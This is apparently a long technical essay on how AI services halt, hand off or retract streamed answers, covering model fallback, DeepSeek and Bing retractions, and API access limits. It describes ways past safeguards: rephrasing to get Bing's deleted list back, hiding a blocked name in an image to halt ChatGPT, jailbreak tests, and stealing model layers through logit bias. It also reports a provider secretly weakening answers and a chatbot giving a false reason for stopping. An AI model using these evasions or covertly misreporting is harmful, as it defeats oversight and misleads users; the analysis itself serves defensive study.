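If Fable 5 declines before writing anything, the fallback model receives the same request and writes the whole answer. The only difference for the user is a longer wait for the first word, because that wait includes the failed attempt.

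A decline midway through a streamed answer is harder to handle because the user already has some of Fable 5's text. Anthropic promises that the handover to a fallback model won't invalidate anything the app has received. The API therefore closes the current block of text, inserts a marker and lets the fallback model continue from the partial answer in the same stream.

Without streaming, the API leaves out the partial answer and gives the fallback model only the original request. Nobody has seen the partial answer, so the fallback model doesn't need to continue it. The same prompt can therefore produce quite different answers depending on whether the developer turned streaming on.

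In the book club example, suppose the first model has access to the whole novel and the fallback model lacks the last chapter. If a classifier stops the answer at "Her brother, whom everyone believed drowned, wrote", a fallback model that starts again from the member's question can't give away the ending. If it continues from the fragment instead, it is given the fact that the brother wrote something and can probably guess the rest. The same could happen with dangerous material if a stronger model has already worked out the difficult step before the classifier reacts. The fallback model's own classifiers are then an important second barrier.

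The treatment of partial text also seems inconsistent. Anthropic tells developers to discard it after an ordinary refusal, but after a fallback to keep the text on both sides of the marker and send it back with the next message. Any text the classifier flagged may therefore remain in the conversation if the user had already received it.

#### Staying with the fallback model

After a conversation switches to a fallback model, Anthropic's API keeps a record of the switch for about an hour. During that time, requests that allow fallback go directly to the fallback model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It saves the cost and delay of attempts that would probably fail again, and it needs only a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the earlier conversation, not the text.

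The disadvantage is that a single false alarm can affect many answers. A programmer who mentions a security flaw in passing may get the weaker model for the next hour of ordinary debugging. The API may also try the first model again at any time, so an app has to be ready for that.

#### What the user is told

A developer can learn of a model switch from the marker in the answer, which names both models and the policy category that caused the switch, or from a separate record that lists every attempt and its tokens. But an app that streams text can't rely on the model name in the first message, because after a halt midway that message still names Fable 5. On later turns under sticky routing there is no marker, since no model has declined, and the developer can tell that the fallback model is answering only from the record of attempts and the model name.

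At launch, Anthropic did not tell users when it applied one group of Fable 5's safeguards. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage about them from the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its abilities and risks. They covered requests that could help to develop competing AI models. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself rather than switch to another model, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective, for instance by changing the prompt or using steering vectors, which shift the model's activations in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

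Open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected strongly. Their objections are understandable, because a user who sees a refusal can try another product, while someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may trust it or waste days looking for their own mistake. Anthropic then told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The safeguards now appear in the API as the category `frontier_llm`.

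### How often fallback happens and what it costs

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That is far more than the 0.05% of traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ refused, though the figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. Much of the difference probably arises because the earlier system targeted weapons, while Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked.

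Anthropic also chose to block requests it considered probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless material, but legitimate users whose requests fall within the margin get a weaker model.

The rate has since moved in both directions. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a revised biology classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's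 tests.

Claude Opus 5, a later model, switches less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools, so a user can trigger a fallback without writing anything suspicious.

#### Benchmark results

An average over all sessions is a poor guide to what people who work in a flagged field experience. Independent benchmarks are a better guide, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects several results for Fable 5 from just after its launch.

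On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions, to a fallback model. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers in Fable 5's score of 64.9, the highest of any model, so that score combines the work of two models.

Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 both with answers from Opus 4.8 included and with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall Vals Index score was 75.14% by the first method and 74.92% by the second. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the second method lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test. The high score shows that fallback works well for science questions of this kind,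 but Opus 4.8 supplied many of the correct answers.

Fallback helped less on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on work that takes many steps, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of the tasks, sometimes switching models partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The affected tasks don't seem to have been harder to begin with, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 24.0% of all tasks. The evaluators give Fable 5 a combined rate of 22.0%, but with 35% of the tasks affected, the average would be about 21%.

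The classifiers have the effect Anthropic wanted in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because that model ends up answering its requests. A defender with a legitimate task therefore gains little by paying for Fable 5.

Testers can misread these results if their software doesn't record the switches. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. *Fallbacks*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute to its testing tool Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, just like a task the model tried and failed. A model with strict safeguards can therefore look incapable. Inspect can treat refusals as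 errors instead, and it counts the fallbacks in each task. It also converts Anthropic's "refusal" into "content_filter", the term Azure uses, so testers can handle different services in the same way.

### Advice without its warning

In all of these figures, a halted answer counts as a failure or as something for another model to finish. For the user, a fragment can be worse than no answer. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take, and the chatbot's full answer would be: "Two 500 mg tablets every four hours, but never more than eight tablets in 24 hours, because an overdose can destroy the liver." If the stream stops after "every four hours", the user is left with instructions for twelve tablets a day, four more than the safe limit.

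A false alarm is especially likely to cut an answer off at a safety warning. Warnings contain words like "overdose" and "destroy", and some streaming guards seem to react to single alarming words, as Fang and colleagues suspected. The guards may also trigger slightly early. The cut would then remove the warning but leave the dose. Checking the complete sentence gives the classifier a better chance of correctly classifying it as harmless.

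Health questions were a source of false alarms for Fable 5. Anthropic expected far fewer interventions on questions about symptoms and lab results after it revised the biology classifier in August 2026. Before that, users who asked such questions often got the weaker model, Opus. The switch does little harm if Opus answers from the beginning. If it happens midway, it can even help, because a fallback model that continues from "every four hours" can still add the limit. An app without a fallback should discard the fragment, as Anthropic advises. It could also release text only at the end of a sentence, which in this example would keep the dose and the limit together.

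### A person in crisis

In a conversation with someone who is thinking about suicide, a chatbot might write, "I'm glad you told me. Are you safe right now? If you have already taken something," and a classifier might stop it there. The missing words could have been advice to call an ambulance. Even if they weren't, a sudden silence or an error message may feel like rejection to a person who has just said something painful.

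Developers usually clear the history so that the chatbot can continue, but this makes the problem worse because the model then answers without anything the person has already said. If the history stays, the classifier may trigger another refusal. Fallback avoids this choice because the second model receives the earlier conversation, and sticky routing normally keeps the person with that model for about an hour.

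An app for the general public should also have a message ready for this situation. The message should be friendly, as Anthropic recommends for refusals, but it should also give the number of a crisis line and make clear that the person can keep writing. The best time to act is before the chatbot begins its answer. A check on the prompt can select a suitable model or bring in a human at a point when the person has only a short wait and no half-finished sentence is left on the screen.

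### An agent that has already acted

Halting an agent may also leave work half done. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent copies the records, deletes the old ones and is about to switch the company's website to the new database when a classifier stops it. No harmful text has reached anyone, but the website no longer works, because stopping the agent doesn't restore the records it deleted.

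A fallback model could finish the job, provided it has a record of what has already happened. The history includes actions from earlier turns and their results. Actions in an interrupted streamed answer are a problem because Anthropic passes only the answer's text to the fallback model and leaves out requests to use a tool. On the next turn, developers are supposed to delete from the history any such requests that came before the switch and were meant for their own software.

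This makes sense if the app waits for the complete answer before it carries out any action, but some apps may start earlier to save time. If the app has already emailed a customer because the interrupted answer requested it, the fallback model will have no record of this and may send the email again. A careful developer would hold all actions until the answer has ended normally, or log completed actions and pass the log to the fallback model. Actions that can't be undone, such as payments, should have a separate check first.

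Large agents often give parts of a task to other agents, but Anthropic's fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls that a tool makes while it runs. A helper agent may therefore stop with a refusal even though the main agent has fallback, and the main agent then has to continue without the helper's part of the task. Anthropic advises developers to set up fallback for every such call and to plan for several refusals within a single turn.

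### The "David Mayer" filter

The classifiers discussed so far try to judge what a text means. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users came across a much simpler check. When they asked "Who is David Mayer?", the chatbot stopped partway through its answer and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response."

404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, also ended the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter that looks for a fixed list of names. The first name on the list was probably that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. Turley had also complained about false claims. OpenAI never explained the list to Ars Technica.

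The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT service, not the model. 404 Media reported that the chat also ended when users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards. That prompt didn't contain the name in its normal form, so the filter must have been checking the answer, at least in that case.

OpenAI first suggested that privacy might explain such gaps. It later said, "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and removed the block on the name David Mayer within about a week. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still produced the error at that time.

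A filter like this can act almost as soon as the name is complete and needs hardly any computation, but it blocks the name in a class list as well as in a false accusation. A teacher with a student called David Mayer would have had to do without ChatGPT's help, as would anyone who shared the name. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, pointed out in The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) that data protection needs a way to distinguish people with the same name.

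Outsiders could also use the filter to stop other people's conversations. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in pale, barely legible type in a picture of a math equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who didn't notice the name would not have known why. Ars Technica added that a website owner could put a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading the page.

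Better classifiers make it harder to trigger a stop deliberately but may not rule it out. Opus 5's classifiers also check files and search results, so someone could try to trigger them by planting text in a document. With fallback, the victim would usually get an answer from a weaker model instead of an error message. ChatGPT users in 2024 lost the whole answer because the app also deleted the text it had already displayed, as The Wall Street Journal described.

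## Removing an answer the user has already seen

A retraction occurs when an app removes or replaces text it has already shown the user because of a check's verdict. ChatGPT's name filter did this in 2024 when it deleted text from the screen. A refusal is not a retraction, and neither is a halt that leaves the partial answer on the screen. Many services combine halting with retraction, so an answer breaks off in mid-sentence and the fragment then disappears. Models trained to discard their own text do not fit this definition, because the model triggers the removal rather than an outside check.

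### Where copies of the text remain

An answer exists in several places, and removing it from one doesn't remove it from the others. When the book club's app shows the whole spoiler about Marta's brother and then replaces it with "This answer is no longer available," it removes only the copy on the screen.

| Copy | If it stays | If it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | The member can finish reading the spoiler. | The member keeps only what she has read so far. |
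| The saved conversation | The spoiler is back when she, or anyone who shares her account, reopens the chat. | Later readers don't see it. |
| The context, meaning the text the model receives with the next message | The model may mention the brother's letters again. | The model can't tell what the member has read. |
| The provider's logs | Staff can find out whether the verdict was right. | Nobody can investigate a complaint. |

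The context is the hardest to get right. Suppose the member asks, "So he's alive?" If the deleted sentence is no longer in the context, the model may be unable to identify "he", or it may explain the ending again. It may also repeat the sentence if the provider leaves it there. The provider could replace the sentence with a short note that a check removed an answer because it revealed the ending. The model could then apologise for the spoiler without adding to it.

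A user who sees an answer disappear may well assume that the provider has deleted it everywhere. Providers have good reasons to keep a copy in their logs, at least for a while, but if they do, the app should avoid misleading wording such as "deleted".

### Bing, February 2023

The best-known early case is a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, at a time when only a small group of testers could use the chatbot. Roose (2023) published the transcript in the New York Times article *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the desires people hide, and what destructive acts might satisfy it.

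Three answers disappeared during the part of the conversation about these fantasies. The first was a list that included hacking and spreading propaganda. A message saying "I am sorry, I don’t know how to discuss this topic" replaced it and suggested looking on bing.com. The second answer was more extreme and mentioned a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes. The third began to explain how to persuade bank and nuclear plant employees to hand over secrets, and both it and the second were replaced by messages similar to the first.

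The filter was inconsistent. After the first deletion, Roose asked for the same kind of list as a pure hypothetical. The chatbot wrote one, which again included hacking and propaganda, and this one stayed on the screen.

Roose also tried to get the deleted answers back. When he asked the chatbot to repeat the third one, it wrote that it had claimed it could hack into any system but had not said how. The deleted answer had in fact begun to explain how. An earlier answer, which Microsoft's filter had not deleted, contained almost the same sentence as the chatbot's reply. The simplest explanation is that the deleted text had been removed from the model's context as well as from the screen, though a model can also misreport text that is still in its context.

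When Roose asked why the second answer had stopped, the chatbot wrote that it had "felt uncomfortable". The chatbot generated this explanation rather than getting it from the filter, but a user could easily take it for the real reason.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the conversation was "part of the learning process" and that the company might try limiting the length of chats. Scott didn't know why the chatbot had written about dark desires. In the remarks Roose published, Scott didn't mention the deletions.

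### Copilot

Microsoft's later chatbot, Copilot, did the same with much milder text. 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes a Reddit user who asked what the slang word "gyatt" means. Copilot started a dictionary-style explanation, saying that people exclaim the word when they see a large bottom, but stopped mid-sentence and deleted the whole answer. It put up a new message that began "Hmm…let’s try a different topic."

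According to 404 Media, Copilot only sometimes deleted its answer. The deletion matches Microsoft's advice to Azure customers, which is to redact displayed text if a safety check later flags it. It's hard to see whom this protected, since the user had asked for a definition and had already read most of it.

### DeepSeek, from January 2025

Retraction became widely known when the Chinese company DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart. Fortune (2025) reported that when asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app typed out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that’s beyond my current scope." *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre* (Tangermann) describes a Reddit user's screen recording of another answer disappearing. The question had asked about a famous picture of a man with grocery bags in front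 of tanks, without naming the square.

Reporters soon noticed that the deletions were erratic. NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* found that the app sometimes withdrew an answer and at other times answered the same question straight away. Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer* describes a prompt about secretly funding protests in Tibet. The app displayed a long chain of reasoning and a complete answer, then replaced both with the stock message, even though the answer mostly urged the user to stay within Chinese law. The same prompt in a new chat produced a full answer that stayed on screen.

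#### The company's description

DeepSeek's fullest explanation of how it retracts answers is probably in its technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a two-step "risk control system". After each round of conversation, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, reviews the question and answer against eleven safety standards, and its review determines whether the dialogue is retracted. One standard requires compliance with "local policies, laws, and regulations", while others cover violence, privacy and medical advice. The system is part of DeepSeek's service, so people who run the model themselves don't get it.

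A check that starts after each round is too late to stop the user from seeing a streamed answer. Such a check is also consistent with what Ars Technica saw, because the question was the same both times but the second model reviewed a different answer.

DeepSeek tested the system on 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English, and then on the same kind of questions combined with jailbreak instructions. A judge model put each result into one of three classes. The share of safe answers below is 100% minus the shares of the other two classes.

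| DeepSeek-R1 | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky questions, model alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Risky questions, with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Jailbreaks, model alone | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Jailbreaks, with risk control | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

On the risky questions, the system replaced about 22 of every 100 answers with rejections. About 17 of those answers had been unsafe and five safe, so nearly a quarter of the rejections removed a safe answer. The system's effect looks much larger against jailbreaks, where unsafe answers fell by 82 percentage points.

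These figures describe only the result after the system has stepped in, not what the user had read by then. If the live app streams an answer and reviews it afterwards, the user may have seen many of those 82 unsafe answers in full. In a related test in 50 languages, a safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none, so an unsafe answer that the user read to the end before it was removed would still earn four points.

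#### What the audits measured

The app must also use checks that the paper doesn't describe. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, describes a test in which the group had DeepSeek list Chinese Nobel laureates. The whole list vanished as soon as the letters "Liu…" appeared, the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name. A review that begins only when the answer is complete could not have removed the list at that point.

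Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough measurements in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 politically sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they sent all 240 versions to each of five services five times and compared the text that arrived over the network with the text on the screen.

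Four of the services, including DeepSeek, blocked some questions before answering, and they blocked those questions in all five runs. Blocks during the answer were much less consistent. Across the five services, 349 questions had their answer blocked partway through at least once, but only 29 (8%) had it blocked every time. For comparison, a filter with a 60% chance of removing each answer would remove all five answers to a question about 8% of the time ($0.6^5 \approx 0.08$).

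The difference makes sense because the question is the same in every run, while the model writes a new answer each time. The exceptions support this explanation. Almost any correct answer to "Who is the leader of China?" contains the name Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek blocked its answer in at least four of the five runs in every language.

About 62% of DeepSeek's 230 blocks interrupted an answer in progress. On average, those answers were almost as long as successful ones when the block arrived, and the same was true of Alibaba's Qwen. Nearly the whole answer had reached the user's computer by the time the app cleared the screen, which Ablove and colleagues call a major information leak.

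The services also differ in what they display:

- DeepSeek and Kimi replace the answer with a message that the topic is out of scope.
- Qwen did something odder with the question about China's leader. It removed a correct two-sentence answer and reported "an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max", followed by a content warning.
- Baidu's chatbot sends the complete answer but shows only part of it, sometimes a word or two.
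- Doubao, from ByteDance, breaks off and presents a refusal that looks like an ordinary reply.

In some cases Baidu and Qwen leave the answer alone and add a warning, which is a milder alternative to retraction.

DeepSeek also suppresses content without visibly retracting it. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's API instead of the app to request comments on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. Twelve requests produced an error or an empty reply. In another 72 cases, the model's reasoning addressed the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords, so a user who saw only the answer would not see anything being deleted. Keyword matching is a crude test, since an answer can discuss an event without naming it, but none of 20 harmless comparison topics failed it.

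The late deletions persisted, though at first they looked like a beginner's mistake. In January 2025 Chris Smith, a reviewer at the technology site BGR, wrote that the check should come before the answer and expected updates to fix the problem. The audit found the same behaviour in March, and the list of laureates vanished later still. There seem to be no prominent new reports from 2026. Providers may now check text before showing it, or reporters may have lost interest.

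### Whom retraction protects

The case for retraction is that less harmful text on the screen means less harm. Spelled out, this needs five premises:

1. The verdict is right, so the text really does break the rules.
2. The reader hasn't taken in the harmful part when it disappears.
3. The reader has no other copy and won't get the text by asking again.
4. Reading on, or reading it again later, would do harm that the first look has not already done.
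5. The removal causes less harm than it prevents.

Premise 1 failed for the word "gyatt", and in DeepSeek's own tests it failed for nearly a quarter of the interventions.

Premise 2 holds more often than one might expect because models write much faster than people read. In the earlier example of parallel checking, the user has read only about 22 of the 200 exposed words when the verdict arrives after 5.5 seconds. Even if the check waits until a 750-word answer is complete, the user still has about nine tenths of it left to read.

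Removing text quickly doesn't prevent harm when the harm fits into a few words. The last four words of the spoiler about Marta's brother, for example, take one second to read. *The Streaming Rollback Problem*, a tianpan.co blog post for engineers, objects to the reassurance in OpenAI's guide that violating text may appear only "briefly", and points out that this is long enough to read a leaked phone number or take a screenshot of a defamatory sentence.

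#### A determined requester

A user who wants instructions for a weapon and knows the app may withdraw them can capture whatever text arrives first, regardless of reading speed. In the audit of DeepSeek and Qwen, nearly all of the text arrived before it was withdrawn. Rephrasing the question may also work. After the first list vanished, Roose rephrased his question as a hypothetical, assured the chatbot that answering wouldn't break its rules, and got a second list.

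The deletion can even encourage such a user, because seeing half a page of instructions before it vanishes shows that the model can write them and that only the filter blocks them. A refusal before the first word would leave the user unsure whether the model could answer.

Premises 2 and 3 are both false here, so retraction gives almost no protection against the people a provider worries about most. The provider has to hold such material back until a check has cleared it. Removing it afterwards may still be worthwhile, since it takes little effort and other people may open the same chat.

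#### A child, an accidental reader and a saved chat

The case for removing text seems stronger when the user is a child. Suppose a ten-year-old asks about a battle for a school project and the answer drifts into a gruesome description of the wounded. If the description disappears after 5.5 seconds, a child reading two words a second will have read about 11 words of it. The child wasn't looking for the description and may not know how to ask for it again. But a paragraph that suddenly vanishes is likely to make a child curious.

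An adult who comes across such a passage by accident is in a similar position, but is less likely to go looking for the rest. Someone who asked for a summary of a crime report and got a graphic account of the injuries will probably be glad to have it removed. Premises 3 and 4 both hold, because this reader doesn't want the text and each further line would make things worse.

The strongest reason to remove an answer the user has already seen is that it may otherwise stay in the chat history for years, where someone can read it later. That reader may be another family member on a shared tablet, or the person who asked. Someone who asked on a bad night about ways to hurt themselves, and got an answer that should never have appeared, may reopen the chat a week later. Removing the answer before then keeps them from rereading it, even if they still remember it.

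Speed hardly matters when a check is meant to protect people who reopen a conversation later. A check that takes an hour is useless for a live stream, but it can still remove an answer from the history before most people return to it. A provider could therefore run a slower and more accurate check on saved answers than it can during streaming. This protects later readers only if the app deletes the saved copy rather than only clearing the screen.

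#### Wrong information

When an answer is false, the app should correct it rather than just remove it. Suppose a chatbot gives a dose of medicine that is twice the safe amount, and a check detects the error a few seconds later. If the app deletes the sentence, the user may still remember the number and will have nothing to compare it with. The app needs to state that the dose was wrong and give the correct one. Crossing out the old figure might be safer than deleting it, because the user can then see which figure the correction refers to.

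### What a disappearing answer does to trust

There appear to be no published user studies of how people react when a chatbot withdraws an answer. Any account of the effects on trust therefore has to rely on news reports, Reddit comments and common sense, all of which give more weight to striking cases than to the many unreported deletions. Researchers could usefully test these effects by withholding, halting or retracting the same answer with different notices, then asking participants what they remember and what they think happened.

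A retraction shows the user which words triggered it, or at least where to look. When the list of laureates vanished at "Liu…", anyone who knew the name could guess the reason. A filter that rejects a question before the answer starts reveals only that something about the question was unacceptable. The provider could make the trigger harder to identify by waiting a few seconds before removing the text, but this would give the user more time to read it, which defeats the purpose of removing it. Withholding avoids this problem because the user never sees the words that triggered the filter.

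Users may also mistake a safety deletion for political censorship, because the two look the same to them. The press described DeepSeek's deletions as censorship, which was correct for answers about Tiananmen Square, but the same system also reviews answers about drugs and self-harm. People who have seen an app delete a historical fact have little reason to believe that its next deletion is for their safety.

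The replacement messages make this worse, because many of them are untrue. Bing said it didn't know how to discuss a topic it had just discussed at length. Qwen's notice began by citing a connection problem. A user who believes such a message will try again or restart the app, and one who doesn't will see that the service lied. DeepSeek's "beyond my current scope" is vaguer but hardly more honest, because a full answer had been on the screen a moment before.

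Users also notice false alarms more easily when an answer is retracted than when it is withheld. If Copilot had withheld its definition of "gyatt", the user would have seen only a refusal and might have assumed there was a reason for it. Instead, the user had read the definition and could see that the filter had misjudged it. The one advantage is that these mistakes are easier to detect, and therefore to complain about, than the omissions Qiu and colleagues measured.

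Finally, deleting text draws attention to it. People who would have skimmed a paragraph want to know what it said once it disappears. The definition of a slang word became a news story because Copilot erased it, and the recording of DeepSeek's vanishing "Tank Man" answer reached many people who had never asked DeepSeek the question. The effect is presumably smaller for one private user, but it works against premise 5 in exactly the cases where the text was nearly harmless.

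Some of these problems come from poor design. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* recommends removing only the offending passage and showing the user that the app has done so. In the book club, the first two sentences about Marta would stay, and the third would become "We removed a sentence because it gave away the ending." This notice is true, and it keeps the removal from looking like a fault. But it also reveals the spoiler to a member who had read the sentence and thought it was back-story. For a dangerous topic, the notice could name a broad category instead of the exact reason.

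An app can remove a single passage only if its safety check can locate the violation. Azure's check is too coarse for this, so an app that uses it can't keep the harmless sentences, but it can still give the user an honest reason for the removal.

### Spoken answers

A voice assistant can stop talking, but it can't retract words the listener has heard or control who else is in the room. Its only remedy is to say more, such as "That was wrong, the limit is eight tablets". A correction works for a mistaken dose, but it makes things worse for a spoiler or a stranger's address, because the listener learns that the words were important.

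Speech makes it easier to hold an answer back. Many voice apps have a language model write text and then convert it into sound, and people speak far more slowly than models write. At 150 words a minute, a voice takes about ten seconds to reach "wrote them last week" in the answer about Marta. A model that produces 50 tokens a second finishes writing the whole answer in less than a second. That leaves more than seven seconds to check the third sentence before the voice begins it. If the sentence fails the check, the app drops it from the queue and says something else, and the member hears no pause.

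On a screen, the same check would have caused a visible delay or a retraction. The first spoken sentence is the exception, because the voice has to wait for the check or start without it. This matters for short replies, since the one-word spoiler "Yes" is over before most checks could finish. The advantage of voice would also shrink if the model generated sound directly, at about the pace of speech.

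A spoken answer leaves no saved chat to reread unless the app keeps a transcript. Many apps do, and someone can then read a sentence that nobody in the room caught when it was spoken. The provider can check and correct the transcript like any other saved text.

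## Which decoding-time defenses work with streaming and limited access

Halting and retraction deal with text the model has already written, while a decoding-time defense changes how the system picks each token or makes it write several versions and keep one. Most of these methods come from researchers who ran the model on their own machines and scored only finished answers. A business that rents a chatbot and streams its output may not have the access a method needs, or the method may make users wait too long.

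### Four levels of access

| Access | What it includes | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The words of the answer | Everyone, including an app builder who reaches the model through another company's software |
| Some token probabilities | The probability of the chosen token and a few alternatives | A business whose API returns them |
| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary, before the choice | Whoever runs the serving engine |
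| Activations and weights | The model's internal numbers and its parameters | The model's developer, or a cloud host that runs an open-weight model |

Each level includes the ones above it. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) compares the first three by the number of token probabilities an API returns. That number is 0 if the API returns only text, usually at most 20 if it returns some probabilities, and the size of the vocabulary if it returns all of them.

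Being able to read probabilities doesn't let a customer change them. Some APIs accept a logit bias, a fixed number that the server adds to the logits of tokens the customer names. The bias applies regardless of context, so a book club that used it to ban "drowned" would lose the word from its answers about every other novel too.

Prefilling gives finer control. The app sends the model the beginning of the model's answer and asks it to continue. A developer could request one token, check it, send everything back and request the next, but a 400-token answer would take 400 requests.

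### What the main APIs expose

Most APIs give token probabilities as logarithms, or logprobs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to stop requesting logprobs unless they had turned off the model's reasoning. Developers can turn off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't get logprobs from the last two.

Logprobs support has also been unreliable. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested several older OpenAI models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for five alternative tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for two. Another developer later got logprobs for 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4.

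*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that Claude has never returned logprobs. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's software with Claude, lists logprobs and logit bias among the settings that the compatibility layer ignores. The layer also rejects any request for more than one answer.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, but Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told it was intended. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still had a section on logprobs in December 2025, but the section was gone by July 2026. A streaming check could hardly have used the logprobs anyway, since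 Pydantic, which makes a library for building agents, documents them only for non-streaming requests.

Providers are also removing prefilling. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's API returns an error if a request ends with the model's own turn and ignores temperature and the other sampling settings. Anthropic dropped prefilling with Claude 4.6. Developers can no longer steer these models' answers one token at a time.

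Some other hosts give more access to logprobs, but most do not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, and found that 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned logprobs. Of these, Azure and Fireworks AI gave five per token, xAI gave eight and the rest gave 20. In May 2026, *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) listed DeepSeek's API and Kimi through Cloudflare as returning up to 20 per token.

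### Why companies restrict logits

Logits can reveal part of the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used OpenAI's API to copy the last layer of two of its models for less than $20. That layer turns a list $g$ of $h$ activations into one logit per token:

$$z = W g$$

The matrix $W$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000, but only $h$ columns, usually a few thousand. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of those columns, whatever the prompt. If $h$ were 2, for example, any third list would be a weighted sum of the first two. An attacker who collects more than $h$ lists can count how many are linearly independent, which gives the model's width, and then reconstruct $W$ up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix.

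OpenAI's API showed only the top five logprobs, so the team used the logit bias to bring other tokens into view. If token $i$ gets a bias of $B$ and a reference token $R$ gets none, the difference between their logprobs $y$ gives the difference between their original logits:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

If a token with a bias of 10 comes back with a logprob 3 above the reference token's, its original logit was 7 below the reference token's. The attacker can recover the whole list of logits by repeating this for every token in the vocabulary.

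The attack cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage, and showed that the models were 1,024 and 2,048 activations wide. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered the width and estimated that extracting the full last layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. They saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers, but OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs.

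Hiding logprobs isn't enough to prevent the attack, because variants worked with a logit bias alone. The attack was ten times cheaper when logprobs were available too. Carlini and colleagues also warned that letting users set the temperature freely might leak logits. Google's migration guide gives no reason for dropping the temperature setting, so any link to that warning is a guess.

A competitor can also use a model's probabilities to train a copy of it. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for" continued with "all" at 0.44 and "the" at 0.33, so an API that returned only those two would hide a total probability of 0.23. According to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), that remainder is the largest possible distance between two full distributions that fit the visible numbers. If the top 20 tokens held 99% of the probability,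 hiding the rest would conceal very little from the competitor.

### Which defenses fit a stream

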